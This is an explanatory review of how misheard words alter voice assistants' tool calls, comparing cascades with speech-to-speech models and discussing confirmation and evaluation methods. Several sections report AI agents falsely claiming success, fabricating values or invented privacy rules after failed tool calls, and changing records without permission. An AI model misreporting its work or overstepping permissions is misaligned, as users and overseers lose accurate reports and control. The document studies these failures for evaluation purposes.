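Misheard words do most of their harm by changing tool calls. Many don't change the call, because the LLM ignores them or infers what the user meant. When one does, the result depends largely on whether the software receiving the call accepts it.

### The decisions inside a tool call

To write a tool call, the LLM must decide whether to act, which tool to use, which arguments to fill in and what values to give them. A one-word recognition error can change any of these decisions. For example, a user might say "Move my Thursday appointment with Dr Patel to three thirty". If the recogniser writes "remove" for "move", the LLM may choose the tool that cancels appointments. If the recogniser drops "to", the LLM may read three thirty as the appointment's current time and put it in the wrong argument. If the recogniser writes "Tuesday"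 for "Thursday", the tool and arguments are right but the day is wrong. And if the user had said "Don't move my Thursday appointment", losing "don't" would make the assistant act when it should have done nothing.

A voice assistant can get one decision right and still get others wrong. Xu and colleagues cite a test with 100 recordings of human speakers in which one model scored 0.876 out of 1 for choosing tools but completed only 60% of the tasks.

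### One wrong word in the same request

Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, measured how much the effect of a transcription error depends on the kind of word that is wrong. Their test, SpeechEvalX, changes one word in a correct transcript. In "Set the temperature to 22", changing "the" to "a" raises the word error rate (WER) as much as changing "22" to "32", but only the wrong number should alter the tool call.

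They made seven altered versions of each of 210 requests, one for each kind of word, and gave them to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open LLM. The correct call was still the one for the original request, because the altered word stood for a recognition error and not a change of mind. A few edits happened to turn a wrong call into a right one, so Wang and colleagues subtracted these:

net loss = (calls that became wrong − calls that became right) / number of requests

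For negations, this is (58 − 4) / 210, or 25.7%. They repeated the test with a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Word changed | Became wrong (Qwen) | Became right (Qwen) | Net loss, Qwen | Net loss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| Number, time or date | 51 | 5 | 21.9% | 19.0% |
| Entity | 40 | 4 | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| Word that selects the action | 30 | 4 | 12.4% | 10.5% |
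| Other argument value | 24 | 4 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Other word with no role in the call | 5 | 2 | 1.4% | 1.0% |

A wrong negation was about nine times as costly as a wrong function word for Qwen. The order was the same for both models.

The sizes of the losses are harder to interpret. Only 51 of the 210 number edits turned a correct call into a wrong one. Nearly all of them should have, because if the transcript has "32" instead of "22", nothing else in the request gives the temperature. Perhaps the rest of the request often did indicate the value, or some edits left it readable, such as "for" in place of "four". Wang and colleagues do not explain the low count. Each request also had to allow a clear one-word edit of every kind, so the 210 requests are probably more complicated than most things people say to an assistant.

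Altogether, 216 of Qwen's calls went from right to wrong. In 103 of them (48%), the model chose the right tool and arguments but gave a wrong value. Another 48 had missing or invalid arguments, 42 used the wrong tool, 17 reversed the decision on whether to act, and 6 were malformed. A developer who checked only the values would therefore miss about half of these errors.

The kind of word edited also helped predict which edits would do harm. Wang and colleagues scored their predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the size and type of the edit and the length and source of the request scored 0.62. Adding two measures of how far the meaning had changed raised the score to 0.70, and adding whether the word mattered to the call raised it to 0.73. Using the word's exact role gave 0.78, which still leaves many outcomes unexplained.

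### Errors that recognisers actually make

Wang and colleagues also ran 594 spoken requests through three speech recognisers and gave the transcripts to Qwen2.5-7B. For 54 of the requests, the right decision was to call no tool.

| | Reference transcript | Whisper large-v3 | SenseVoice-Small | Paraformer-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | none | 6.3% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Correct overall | 82.3% | 74.9% | 73.2% | 71.9% |
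| Right tool | 91.3% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Right arguments, given the right tool | 89.5% | 85.1% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Correctly made no call | 88.9% | 85.2% | 83.3% | 81.5% |

Recognition errors lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 points, but the model failed on 17.7% of requests even with a perfect transcript. That is about 70% of the failure rate with Whisper transcripts and 63% of the rate with Paraformer transcripts. Both LLMs in the study are small and date from 2024, so a stronger model would probably fail less often on perfect transcripts. The voices were synthetic, and each request needed at most one call.

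In real transcripts, a failed call followed 20 of the 42 with a wrong negation (48%), compared with 35 of the 104 with a wrong number (34%) and 37 of the 128 with a wrong entity (29%). Wrong numbers and wrong entities were still each involved in more failures than wrong negations, because the recognisers made those errors more often. Some transcripts contained several errors, so these counts overlap and do not isolate the effect of any one wrong word.

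Function words appear to matter little outside tool calls too. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, altered maths problems, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions in ways typical of typing and speech, then gave them to five LLMs with up to about 14 billion parameters. Dropping function words reduced accuracy by 0.2% relative to the original questions, and replacing words with others that sound the same reduced it by 0.4%.

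By far the largest loss, 24.1%, came from having an LLM compress the question, as some dictation software does. Compression changed the meaning of some questions, but the loss was still 14.9% among those that another LLM judged unchanged in meaning. Shortening transcripts before the main LLM reads them could therefore do more harm than a recogniser that drops a few small words.

### Speech can change whether the model acts

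SpeechEvalX gives the LLM only text. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared written and spoken versions of the same request. It took existing tests of tool calling, which already had tool descriptions and verified answers, and used speech synthesis to read the user's message aloud in six voices. The tools and correct answers stayed the same, so a model's results on the written and spoken versions could be compared directly.

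In the main test, all 313 requests needed a tool call. Only the user's last message was spoken, and the models read the earlier conversation as text. For three models, Laskar and colleagues sorted the calls that were exactly right in text but wrong in speech into four types:

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with written requests | 73.0 | 64.0 | 62.2 |
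| Score with spoken requests | 70.4 | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Failures: wrong decision about using a tool | 25.8% | 37.4% | 30.4% |
| Failures: wrong tool | 11.8% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| Failures: missing, invalid or misplaced arguments | 5.2% | 2.8% | 14.6% |
| Failures: wrong values | 57.2% | 54.3% | 39.5% |

Wrong values were again the most common failure, which is consistent with the models mishearing names and numbers. But between a quarter and more than a third of the failures were wrong decisions about whether to use a tool. Laskar and colleagues conclude that better speech recognition alone may not close the gap between text and speech.

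Some of these failures may have little to do with speech. Qwen3-Omni had 329 of them in roughly 1,880 spoken requests, or about one in six, but its average score fell by only 1.8 points, so many other requests must have gone better in speech than in text. The models can also give different answers to the same input. Hu and colleagues found that in 7.5% of cases, repeating a question changed whether the answer was correct. Determining how many of the 329 failures the audio caused would require a second run on the written requests.

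A decision scored as wrong in this test was not always bad for the user. When a user asked for a hotel in Portland, one model asked for the dates and any preferences. That is a sensible question, but the test counted it as a failure because the verified answer was to search immediately.

A second test, with 300 requests, included cases where the model should not call a tool. All three models were less accurate on these than on requests that needed one. Qwen3-Omni was right on 92.7% of the spoken requests that needed a tool and 43.9% of those that did not. The figures were 85.2% and 73.1% for GPT-Realtime-1.5, and 74.1% and 58.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live.

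This tendency also appears outside speech. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) cites a test of 17 leading models that paired situations calling for action with similar ones calling for restraint. On average, the models scored 21 points higher when they should act, and the best model handled both situations in a pair correctly only 59.5% of the time. Speech adds reasons for restraint that may not appear in a transcript, since a clear command can come from a bystander or a television.

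Vague wording can matter more than the change from text to speech. Laskar and colleagues had LLMs replace details in the written requests with phrases such as "this airport" or "that day", while leaving enough information in the earlier conversation to answer. Qwen3-Omni's score fell 24.6 points, from 62.2 to 37.6, compared with a drop of 1.8 points from switching to speech. People often talk this way, so testing with carefully written requests read aloud probably makes spoken tool use look easier than it is.

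### Rejected calls and accepted calls

When a misheard order number matches no order, the shop's software returns an error, and the LLM can ask the caller to repeat the number. The LLM may instead keep retrying, as Fan and colleagues observed, but the order stays unchanged and the failure is easy to find afterwards.

If the wrong number belongs to another order, the software changes that order and returns the same kind of confirmation as for a correct call. The wrong value has passed every automatic check by then, so the caller is the person most likely to notice it.

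How often a wrong value goes undetected depends on the kind of value. Payment card numbers include a check digit, calculated from the other digits, so a number with any single wrong digit is invalid. Misheard dates are harder to detect because nearly all of them are real dates. Errors in common surnames are also hard to detect, because a search for the wrong name will often find somebody.

LLMs also behave very differently when software reports a failure than when it doesn't. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance and forced it to call the right tool. They had the tool either return an error or report "ok" with missing or damaged data, so the model never received a usable answer. They counted a reply as false if the model gave a value that the data did not support, or declined for an invented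 reason such as a privacy rule.

| What the tool returned | False replies |
|---|---|
| A server error or timeout | 0.0% |
| "ok" with the response cut off | 3.5% |
| "ok" with no data | 8.1% |
| "ok" without the field it needed | 14.0% |
| "ok" with outdated or unavailable information | 18.6% |
| "ok" with an unreadable value | 23.3% |
| "ok" with the value blanked out | 45.3% |

The model made false statements only when the tool did not report an error and the model had to infer that the call had failed. The "no data" case is common in voice assistants, because a search for a misheard name may run without an error and return an empty list. Sethi and colleagues looked for mistakes such as treating missing data as "none", which in a voice assistant could become "You have no appointments on Thursday".

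A short added instruction reduced the overall rate of false replies from 14.1% to 0.9%. It required the model to mark the retrieval as OK or FAILED on a line before its answer, and listed what should count as a failure. In a cascade, a developer could remove this line before speech synthesis. None of the nine agent frameworks examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed.

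This remedy would not help with the wrong Dr Patel, because the tool returns a complete, readable and current record, so the model could truthfully mark the retrieval as OK.

### How a wrong record spreads

After the assistant saves a wrong change to the calendar, it treats that change as correct in later steps. If the user asks for a reminder an hour before the appointment, the LLM reads the changed entry and sets the reminder for the wrong time. If she asks what she has on Tuesday, the assistant repeats the mistake. Checking the calendar again will not reveal the error, because the wrong entry is now stored there.

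*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a text-based agent that spread an error while booking a trip. After clicking on a web page, the agent said it could see the reservation details, although it had not taken the snapshot it needed to check the page. It then created two real Google Calendar events with flight times, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. Anyone who opened the calendar later would see no sign that the agent had never checked the booking.

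Long-term memory can make such errors last longer. Xu and colleagues warn that when an assistant summarises its stored memories, it may lose a statement's source and date, or a later correction. A misheard preference could then affect how the assistant handles requests weeks later. Deleting the preference from memory may not be enough if the assistant has already used it in a plan or a pending tool call.

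A user's correction may also come too late. People often change a request while they are still speaking, as in "Tuesday, no, Thursday", and Xu and colleagues cite tests in which models committed to the first version before the correction arrived. If the assistant has already sent the call, it has to move Thursday's appointment and also put Tuesday's back. If it treats the correction as a new request, it will move Thursday's appointment without restoring Tuesday's, leaving a wrong entry that the user has no reason to look for.

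Xu and colleagues identify three useful points at which to stop an error: before the assistant sends the call, after it sees the result, and before it tells the user that the task is done. If the error isn't caught by the last point, the assistant gives the user a false report.

### How often agents report success falsely

In one *τ-Voice* call, Gemini Live said it had updated an address when it had not called any tool, and the caller hung up satisfied. There is little data on how often voice assistants claim to have done something they haven't, but several studies have measured this in text-based agents.

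In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 customer-service conversations by eight LLMs on the text benchmark that *τ-Voice* takes its tasks from. Advani identified failed tasks from the final state of the database, then searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to".

| Tasks | Conversations | Failures | Agent claimed success | Agent admitted failure or handed over |
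|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% |

The remaining messages were unclear. In about one in ten airline and retail conversations, the agent failed the task but claimed success. Such claims almost disappeared in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the phone. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result, but Advani had only one set of such tasks and treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

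The share of failures that the model reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons before it answers, but it often reasoned that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

These figures probably overstate false reports of completion in the strict sense. A task fails if any part of the database is wrong, so an agent that truthfully reports a refund but forgets to change an address could count as falsely claiming success. Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them. He also studied coding agents that work with email, shopping and music apps and record "success" or "fail" in a database, which avoids having to interpret phrases. The agents had recorded "success" for 75.8% of the failed tasks that had a recorded status. The models were older, such as GPT-4o, and he left out agents that always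 recorded success.

Newer models still overstate what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of documents or code. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of those that opened every file.

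These percentages show that a current model's claim to have finished a task is weak evidence that it did the work. They don't predict how often a voice assistant will lie about a calendar, because a long file review is very different from moving an appointment. A caller may also have less to check, since they may hear only one sentence instead of getting a written report they can compare with the files.

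Voice assistants also have a reason to speak before a task is finished, because a tool can take several seconds and silence makes callers think the call has dropped. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a speech model that is allowed to say work is starting but not to claim success before the task completes, and its evaluation penalises premature promises. While a calendar tool runs, for example, an assistant can fill the silence with "I'm moving that now" instead of "I've moved that", which would be false if the calendar returned an error.

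### Reading values back before acting

An assistant can guard against a wrong value by repeating it to the user before making the change. Older assistants did this routinely, but according to *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, current audio agents have largely abandoned it. Confirming everything would be tiresome, so the developer has to choose what the assistant reads back.

The SpeechEvalX results favour confirming numbers, dates, names and negations, but the need for confirmation also depends on what the assistant is about to do. A wrong search is easy to redo, so it rarely needs confirmation, while a payment or a cancellation usually does. The assistant can best confirm a negation by stating the intended result, as in "So I'll leave Thursday's appointment where it is?", because a user who hears only "Thursday, Dr Patel" cannot tell whether the assistant recognised the word "don't".

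Ray and Barres found that confirmation helps, but it made each of their calls more than 20 seconds longer. That delay is reasonable when a user gives a new delivery address, but far too long for setting a kitchen timer.

A quicker method is to include the value in the next question, such as "What time on Thursday?", and treat it as confirmed if the user doesn't object. *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System* (1995) compared two travel systems, one of which used this method for the city. That system's conversations were shorter, but poor recognition led to more turns spent on repairs.

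When an assistant asks the user to confirm an action, it can also mishear the answer. In a 1996 study, *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue*, 16 people planned routes with a computer by speech and by keyboard. Seven attempts failed, four of them because the system proposed an inefficient route and misheard the user's rejection as acceptance. Modern recognisers are much better, but an assistant that misheard "no" as "yes" would still carry out the action the user had rejected.

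Even if the assistant hears the caller's "no" correctly, it may keep the old value or invent another, as some assistants did in Ray and Barres's test. The assistant can also mispronounce a value it has stored correctly. Bogavelli and colleagues found that most errors in the assistants' spoken output involved codes and similar values. A caller who hears an unfamiliar code cannot tell from the context that it is wrong. If the caller supplied the code, she may "correct" a stored value that was already right.

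People also stop paying attention if the assistant asks for confirmation too often. Users of Claude Code, a programming tool, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users approve dangerous ones. But someone who has confirmed thirty correct appointments is unlikely to listen closely to the next one.

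If the assistant only reads back the transcript, the user cannot tell that the LLM has found the wrong Dr Patel. The assistant would do better to search first and then describe the entry it is about to change: "Your dental check-up on Thursday at ten, moving to three thirty?" This takes little longer to say and includes details the user did not supply, so she can notice if they are wrong. The assistant asks this before making the change, so it has to read the entry again afterwards to find out whether the calendar has the new time.

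## Whether assistants that work directly from sound avoid these errors

One possible remedy for information lost in transcription is to skip the transcript. A search engine can match documents to the recording itself, and a speech model (an LLM that takes audio as input) can choose an action without a separate recogniser.

Access to the sound does not guarantee correct hearing, though. SpeechGym's model worked directly from sound and still often got values wrong.

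### Searching from the recording

Google has used direct retrieval from sound in its voice search since at least October 2025. Variani and Riley (2025), in *Speech-to-Retrieval (S2R)*, give the example of a user who asks for "the Scream painting", meaning the work by Edvard Munch. If the recogniser mistakes the "m" for an "n", the engine searches for "screen painting" and returns pages about painting screens.

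The new system searches by similarity and does not have to choose between the words "scream" and "screen" at any stage. One encoder turns spoken queries into vectors (lists of numbers), and another does the same for documents. Google trained the encoders together on spoken queries paired with relevant documents, so that each query's vector would lie close to the vectors of its documents. A ranking system then combines the similarity of the vectors with hundreds of other signals.

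To measure the cost of transcription errors, Variani and Riley ran the same searches with a recogniser's transcripts and with transcripts made by people. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which depends on how far down the list the first correct result appears:

MRR = (1/Q) × Σ (1 / rank of the first correct result)

Q is the number of queries. If the first correct results for three queries are in first, second and fourth place, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58. If a transcription error moves the first query's result from first to fourth place, the MRR falls to 0.33.

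The human transcripts scored higher in every language tested, but languages with a lower WER did not reliably have a higher MRR. Variani and Riley conclude that the kind of error matters as well as the number. Search may also work better in some languages than others even with perfect transcripts, so comparing languages is only a rough test of how useful WER is.

Searching directly from sound worked significantly better than searching with the recogniser's transcripts, and nearly as well as searching with human transcripts. Variani and Riley do not explain how Google trained the text search used for comparison, so some of the gain may come from training the new system on spoken queries and their documents.

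Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *SSEmb* by using the same text-embedding model in both designs. In the cascade, this model received a transcript from Whisper. For direct search, they trained a small adapter that gave each recording nearly the same vector as its correct transcript. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how well each design ranked the relevant passages. The English results use the largest embedding model, and the others use the smallest.

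| Questions | Search from transcript | Search from sound |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, English | 0.789 | 0.766 |
| MuSiQue, English | 0.779 | 0.728 |
| Mr. TyDi, English | 0.762 | 0.724 |
| Mr. TyDi, Japanese | 0.682 | 0.586 |
| Mr. TyDi, Thai | 0.693 | 0.709 |

The cascade did better on all three English sets and in five of the six other languages. Thai was the exception, probably because Whisper makes more errors in it. Searching directly from sound was 2.4 to 2.7 times as fast in English, because it skipped transcription.

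The English adapter was trained on only 190 hours of speech. Training on more than 46,000 hours closed most of the smallest model's gap on HotpotQA, but only about a quarter of its gap on MuSiQue. Limited training therefore explains some of the cascade's lead, though perhaps not all.

Those recordings were clean and synthetic, which makes them easier for a recogniser to transcribe. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DUPAR*, added noise to spoken questions about a specialised collection of 1,890 passages. With clean speech, the right passage was among the first ten results for 88.6% of questions when the system searched directly from sound and 89.2% when it used transcripts. When the speech had about three times the power of the noise, the figures fell to 86.2% and 60.8%. However, they had trained their audio encoder on 21,150 recordings of questions about the same collection and left the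 text encoder unchanged, so the comparison favours direct search.

The full design also keeps the transcript as a fallback. It first uses the sound to search a small set of passages related to those it found in the previous turn. If no match is close enough, it searches the whole collection with both the sound and the transcript. On 31 follow-up questions where the previous search had found the correct evidence, searching the small set raised the share with the right passage ranked first from 35% to 68%. If the previous search had instead found the wrong Dr Patel's records, the next search could have stayed among them.

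A speech model can also select evidence after the search. In *Attention-guided Evidence Grounding for Spoken Question Answering*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model a spoken question and several passages. They used the model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each part of its input, to mark the passages most likely to contain the answer. On the SQuAD reading test, its choice of passages had an F1 of 80.0%, compared with 79.1% for the best cascade, and it took 238 milliseconds instead of 625.

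The small lead in accuracy probably comes more from training than from the use of sound. Before Yang and colleagues trained the model on the same kinds of questions, its F1 was 43.5%. Transcription errors also seem to have lowered the cascades' scores only slightly. Switching from the weakest recogniser to the best raised their F1 by less than a point, while doubling the size of the model that ranked the passages raised it by about five.

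### Understanding spoken commands

In 2024, cascades were far better at answering spoken requests than open speech models. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gave a cascade of Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B an overall score of 79.1 out of 100, while the best open speech model scored 55.7. LLaMA-Omni, built on the same version of Llama, scored 74.3 with written requests and 37.5 with spoken ones, so its main weakness was in handling spoken input. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio scored 86.4, already close to the 87.2 of a cascade with GPT-4o.

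Open speech models have since caught up on some tasks. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Omni with cascades that combined Whisper with a text model of similar size from the same family. Both designs were trained on the same written commands and tested on spoken ones. The table shows percentages for the larger models, with clean speech and with background voices as loud as the speaker.

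| Measure | Speech model, clean | Cascade, clean | Speech model, noisy | Cascade, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple home commands, fully correct | 99.3 | 98.3 | 65.8 | 60.2 |
| Varied home requests, right intent | 86.0 | 82.0 | 33.3 | 26.1 |
| Entities in those requests (F1) | 65.1 | 59.8 | 22.4 | 20.7 |
| Function calls for a home product, fully correct | 90.2 | 89.7 | 55.3 | 44.8 |

The speech model did better than the cascade, except that with the smaller models its lead on entities disappeared in heavier noise. It still lost a lot of information. With the correct text, both designs had an F1 of 83% to 84% for entities. Replacing the text with clean speech lowered this by 18 points for the speech model and 24 for the cascade.

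In moderate noise, for example, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade tried to deactivate an object called "feet". The speech model correctly lowered the heat. Whisper also turned a question about rain on Monday into "Is it going straight on Monday?", which the cascade treated as a question about transport. The speech model also interpreted this request correctly.

But when a user asked for rap music, Whisper transcribed the request correctly and the speech model chose rock. This error could be harder for software to catch, because "rock" is a valid genre, while a home system probably has no device called "feet".

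Some speech models lose more accuracy in noise than a cascade does. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* also tested models with background voices as loud as the speaker. A Whisper cascade lost between 0.5% and 4.2% in accuracy across the tasks, while the speech models lost between 3.9% and 12.7% on the tests of sentiment and common-sense reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the cascade by 2.0 points on sentiment in clean audio but trailed it by 5.6 in noise. Choi and colleagues used the same version of Whisper, so the opposite results probably come from differences in the speech models, their training or the tasks.

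### Complete calls

*EVA-Bench*, by Bogavelli and colleagues, compares the designs over complete customer-service calls. Besides the seven cascades, it covers three speech-to-speech models and two hybrids, in which a model takes in sound but writes text for a separate speech synthesiser.

Each system handled 213 scenarios five times. An automated caller followed a decision tree so that it would make the same choices in each run. If the caller strayed from its instructions or misspoke, the software discarded the call and ran it again. This happened in 12% of the trials the researchers examined.

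Authentication was the main bottleneck in *τ-Voice*, and it is a useful test of how well each design captures exact values.

| Design | Authenticated, all calls | Authenticated, finished calls only |
|---|---|---|
| Cascades | 60–89% | 73–94% |
| Hybrids | 84–92% | 86–94% |
| Speech-to-speech models | 83–93% | 84–94% |

The best cascades did better than the weakest speech-to-speech model, but on average the speech-to-speech models were 11 points ahead across all calls.

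Much of that gap came from calls that the cascades never finished. Several cascades often stopped responding, typically after the caller gave a short reply such as "Yes, that's correct" or spelled out a code. If this happens before authentication, the call counts as a failure even if the assistant transcribed every word correctly.

Among finished calls, the cascade with GPT-5.4 authenticated 94% of callers, compared with 85% across all calls, and matched the best speech-to-speech model. The average gap between cascades and speech-to-speech models shrank to about 4 points. Excluding unfinished calls may overstate the cascades' performance, because some of those calls stalled on codes that were hard to recognise.

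Task completion rates also overlapped between the designs. The best speech-to-speech model, GPT-Realtime-1.5, completed 73.9% of tasks, and the best cascade, the Scribe recogniser with Gemini 3 Flash, completed 73.6%. The smaller GPT-Realtime-mini completed 34.5%, so the choice of model mattered more than the design.

One of the hybrids also used Gemini 3 Flash, but gave it the audio instead of Scribe's transcript. This hybrid authenticated slightly more callers in finished calls (94%, compared with 90%) but completed fewer tasks (67%, compared with 74%). The two systems ran calls on different software and used different speech synthesis, and the margins of error for task completion overlap. Still, there is little sign that access to the audio made Gemini more successful overall.

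The best evidence for working directly from sound comes from the calls that combined a French accent with coffee-shop noise. In these calls, the speech-to-speech models' task completion fell by no more than 5 points on average, compared with 19 for the cascades. The accent alone did not significantly reduce the accuracy of any speech-to-speech model. However, the test used only one accented voice and one kind of noise, and task completion fell much less for some cascades than for others.

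Working from sound did not prevent bad decisions. The speech-to-speech models broke a company rule in 69% to 88% of calls, for example by changing a record without permission. Cascades broke one in 28% to 73% of calls. The comparison is not entirely fair, because an assistant that gets further into a call has more chances to break a rule.

Three speech-to-speech models are also too few to judge the design as a whole, and they are no longer the newest. OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime conversations* now features GPT-Realtime-2.1.

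### The transcript as evidence

When a cascaded assistant moves the wrong appointment, an investigator can compare the recording with the transcript to see whether "Thursday" had become "Tuesday" before the LLM acted. A speech-to-speech model produces no such transcript, so mishearing and misjudgement can look the same in the trace, as they can in SpeechGym.

Bogavelli and colleagues also faced this problem. They could score the transcription of names and codes only for cascades, and they judged the speech-to-speech and hybrid systems against the words that the simulated caller was meant to say. A developer can keep the recording of a real call, but cannot tell from it which words the model recognized.

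A common answer is to make a transcript alongside the conversation. OpenAI offers this, but the transcript comes from a separate recogniser and may arrive before or after the assistant's reply. OpenAI tells developers to treat the transcript as guidance "rather than precisely what the model heard".

The transcript can differ a lot from what the model heard. Sathurshanath, in *Gemini Live API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes telling an assistant "My wifi doesn't work". The transcript read "My wife isn't well", but the assistant responded correctly about the wifi. Someone reading that transcript would wrongly conclude that the assistant had misheard. The opposite case could be more misleading. If the separate recogniser correctly writes "Thursday" but the model hears "Tuesday", an investigator might blame the model's reasoning.

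OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) suggests having the speech model transcribe the recording in a second request, instead of using a separate recogniser. In its example, the recogniser produced "I had otoo accident", while the speech model correctly recognised "auto accident". The second request costs about 3 to 5 times as much as the recogniser if it covers only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it includes the whole conversation.

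Even this transcript does not show how the model interpreted the audio the first time, because the second request is a new run with different instructions. The model could act on "Tuesday" and then write "Thursday". Including the whole conversation in the second request can make the transcript more accurate but less useful as evidence. If the user mentioned Thursday earlier, the model may use that context to write the correct day even if it misrecognized the word in the latest turn.

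So far, researchers can recover only part of the text inside a speech model. When *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* decoded text from the internal state of Ultravox, only about a third of the tokens appeared in the correct transcript. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the decoded text included "the House of Commons in July".

When a copy of Ultravox's underlying LLM received this decoded text, it gave nearly the same answers as Ultravox when sorting news by topic, but not when judging sentiment. The method can lose the date in a request, so it would be a poor way to investigate an appointment made for the wrong day. It also requires access to the model's internal state, which Google does not provide for Gemini.

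Some developers on the Gemini forum use a simpler method, in which the speech model first writes out the user's request and sends it to a tool. One found that this produced correct Chinese when the separate transcript was in Japanese or Korean. He passes the text to another LLM, which works out the response. This typically adds one or two seconds. The trace then contains the words that the second LLM acted on, but the system is again a cascade, with the speech model as its recogniser.

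## Tests that reveal a failure and measure each stage's share

To check whether an assistant moved the right appointment, an evaluator can look at the transcript, the reply, the tool call or the calendar, but any one of these can look correct after a failed run. None of them shows how the run would have gone with a better recogniser or a better search, so measuring a stage's share of the failures requires changing only that stage and repeating the tasks.

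### What each kind of evidence shows

In the request to move Thursday's appointment with Dr Patel, each kind of evidence answers a different question.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript accuracy | Whether the recogniser wrote "Thursday" | The wrong Dr Patel |
| A judge's rating of the reply | Whether the reply is clear and fits the request | A false "Done", if the judge sees only the conversation |
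| A correct tool call | Whether the LLM chose the right tool and values | An error returned by the calendar |
| A final-state check | Whether the right appointment moved and nothing else changed | The stage at fault, and harm that leaves the calendar unchanged |

A low word error rate can hide a wrong name or code, so Bogavelli and colleagues also score names and codes separately. That score does not test any of the assistant's later decisions.

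Scores for tool calls depend heavily on how much of the call has to be right. In *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) audited the published results of NemotronLabs VoiceChat, a speech-to-speech model. The model's F1 for choosing tools was 82.5%, but it got every tool and argument right in only 33.0% of tasks. Part of the gap arises because F1 gives credit for getting some of the tools right. Still, a developer who saw only the higher figure would badly overestimate how often the model gets a whole task right. Neither figure measures what happened after a call, since the tests compared the calls with reference answers and did not check any database.

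### Correct results reached the wrong way

A final-state check compares the database after the call with the state it should be in. Bogavelli and colleagues do this by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the whole database. Any wrong, missing or extra change makes the hashes differ, and the run fails. No judge has to interpret the conversation, and the assistant can't pass by claiming success.

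The check also does not cover how the assistant reached the result. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined this in *Beyond Task Completion*, using three LLMs that handled retail and airline tasks by text. They called a success "corrupt" if the agent broke or misstated a rule, gave false data, claimed an action it had not taken, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered.

| Model | Retail, all successes | Retail, without corrupt ones | Airline, all successes | Airline, without corrupt ones |
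|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

On retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi by the ordinary measure but lower once corrupt successes were excluded. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, but the researchers read all 131 airline runs it had labeled corrupt successes and agreed with 94% to 95% of the labels. They did not check the runs GPT-5 had passed as thoroughly, so the true number of corrupt successes could be higher.

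The percentages give a misquoted baggage rule the same weight as an unauthorised refund. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports violations that differ in seriousness. Its software, AgentPex, found 723 instances of broken rules in runs with perfect outcome scores. In 449 of them, the agent combined text with a tool call in one message, which the instructions prohibited but a customer might never notice. In 11 others, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator, which could produce a wrong price.

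### When another model does the judging

Rules about conversation are hard to check with code, so evaluators often use an LLM instead. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with three human annotators on 242 customer-service conversations. The LLM judges roughly matched the humans on whether the agent used turns efficiently, but gave much higher scores for achieving the caller's goal after a recognition error. In the telecoms conversations, the baseline human annotator gave an average of 0.05 out of 1 for this, while the judges gave 0.27 and 0.32. An evaluator who relied on these judges would underestimate the damage from mishearing.

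The same annotator scored the safety of irreversible actions at 0.99, while the judges gave it about 0.19. Singh and colleagues think the judges were inconsistent about calls that the agent passed to a human, sometimes treating a sensible handover as a failure to finish the task. Human scores can also be unreliable. For one set of telecoms conversations, the three annotators counted an average of 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns, respectively, to recover from an error.

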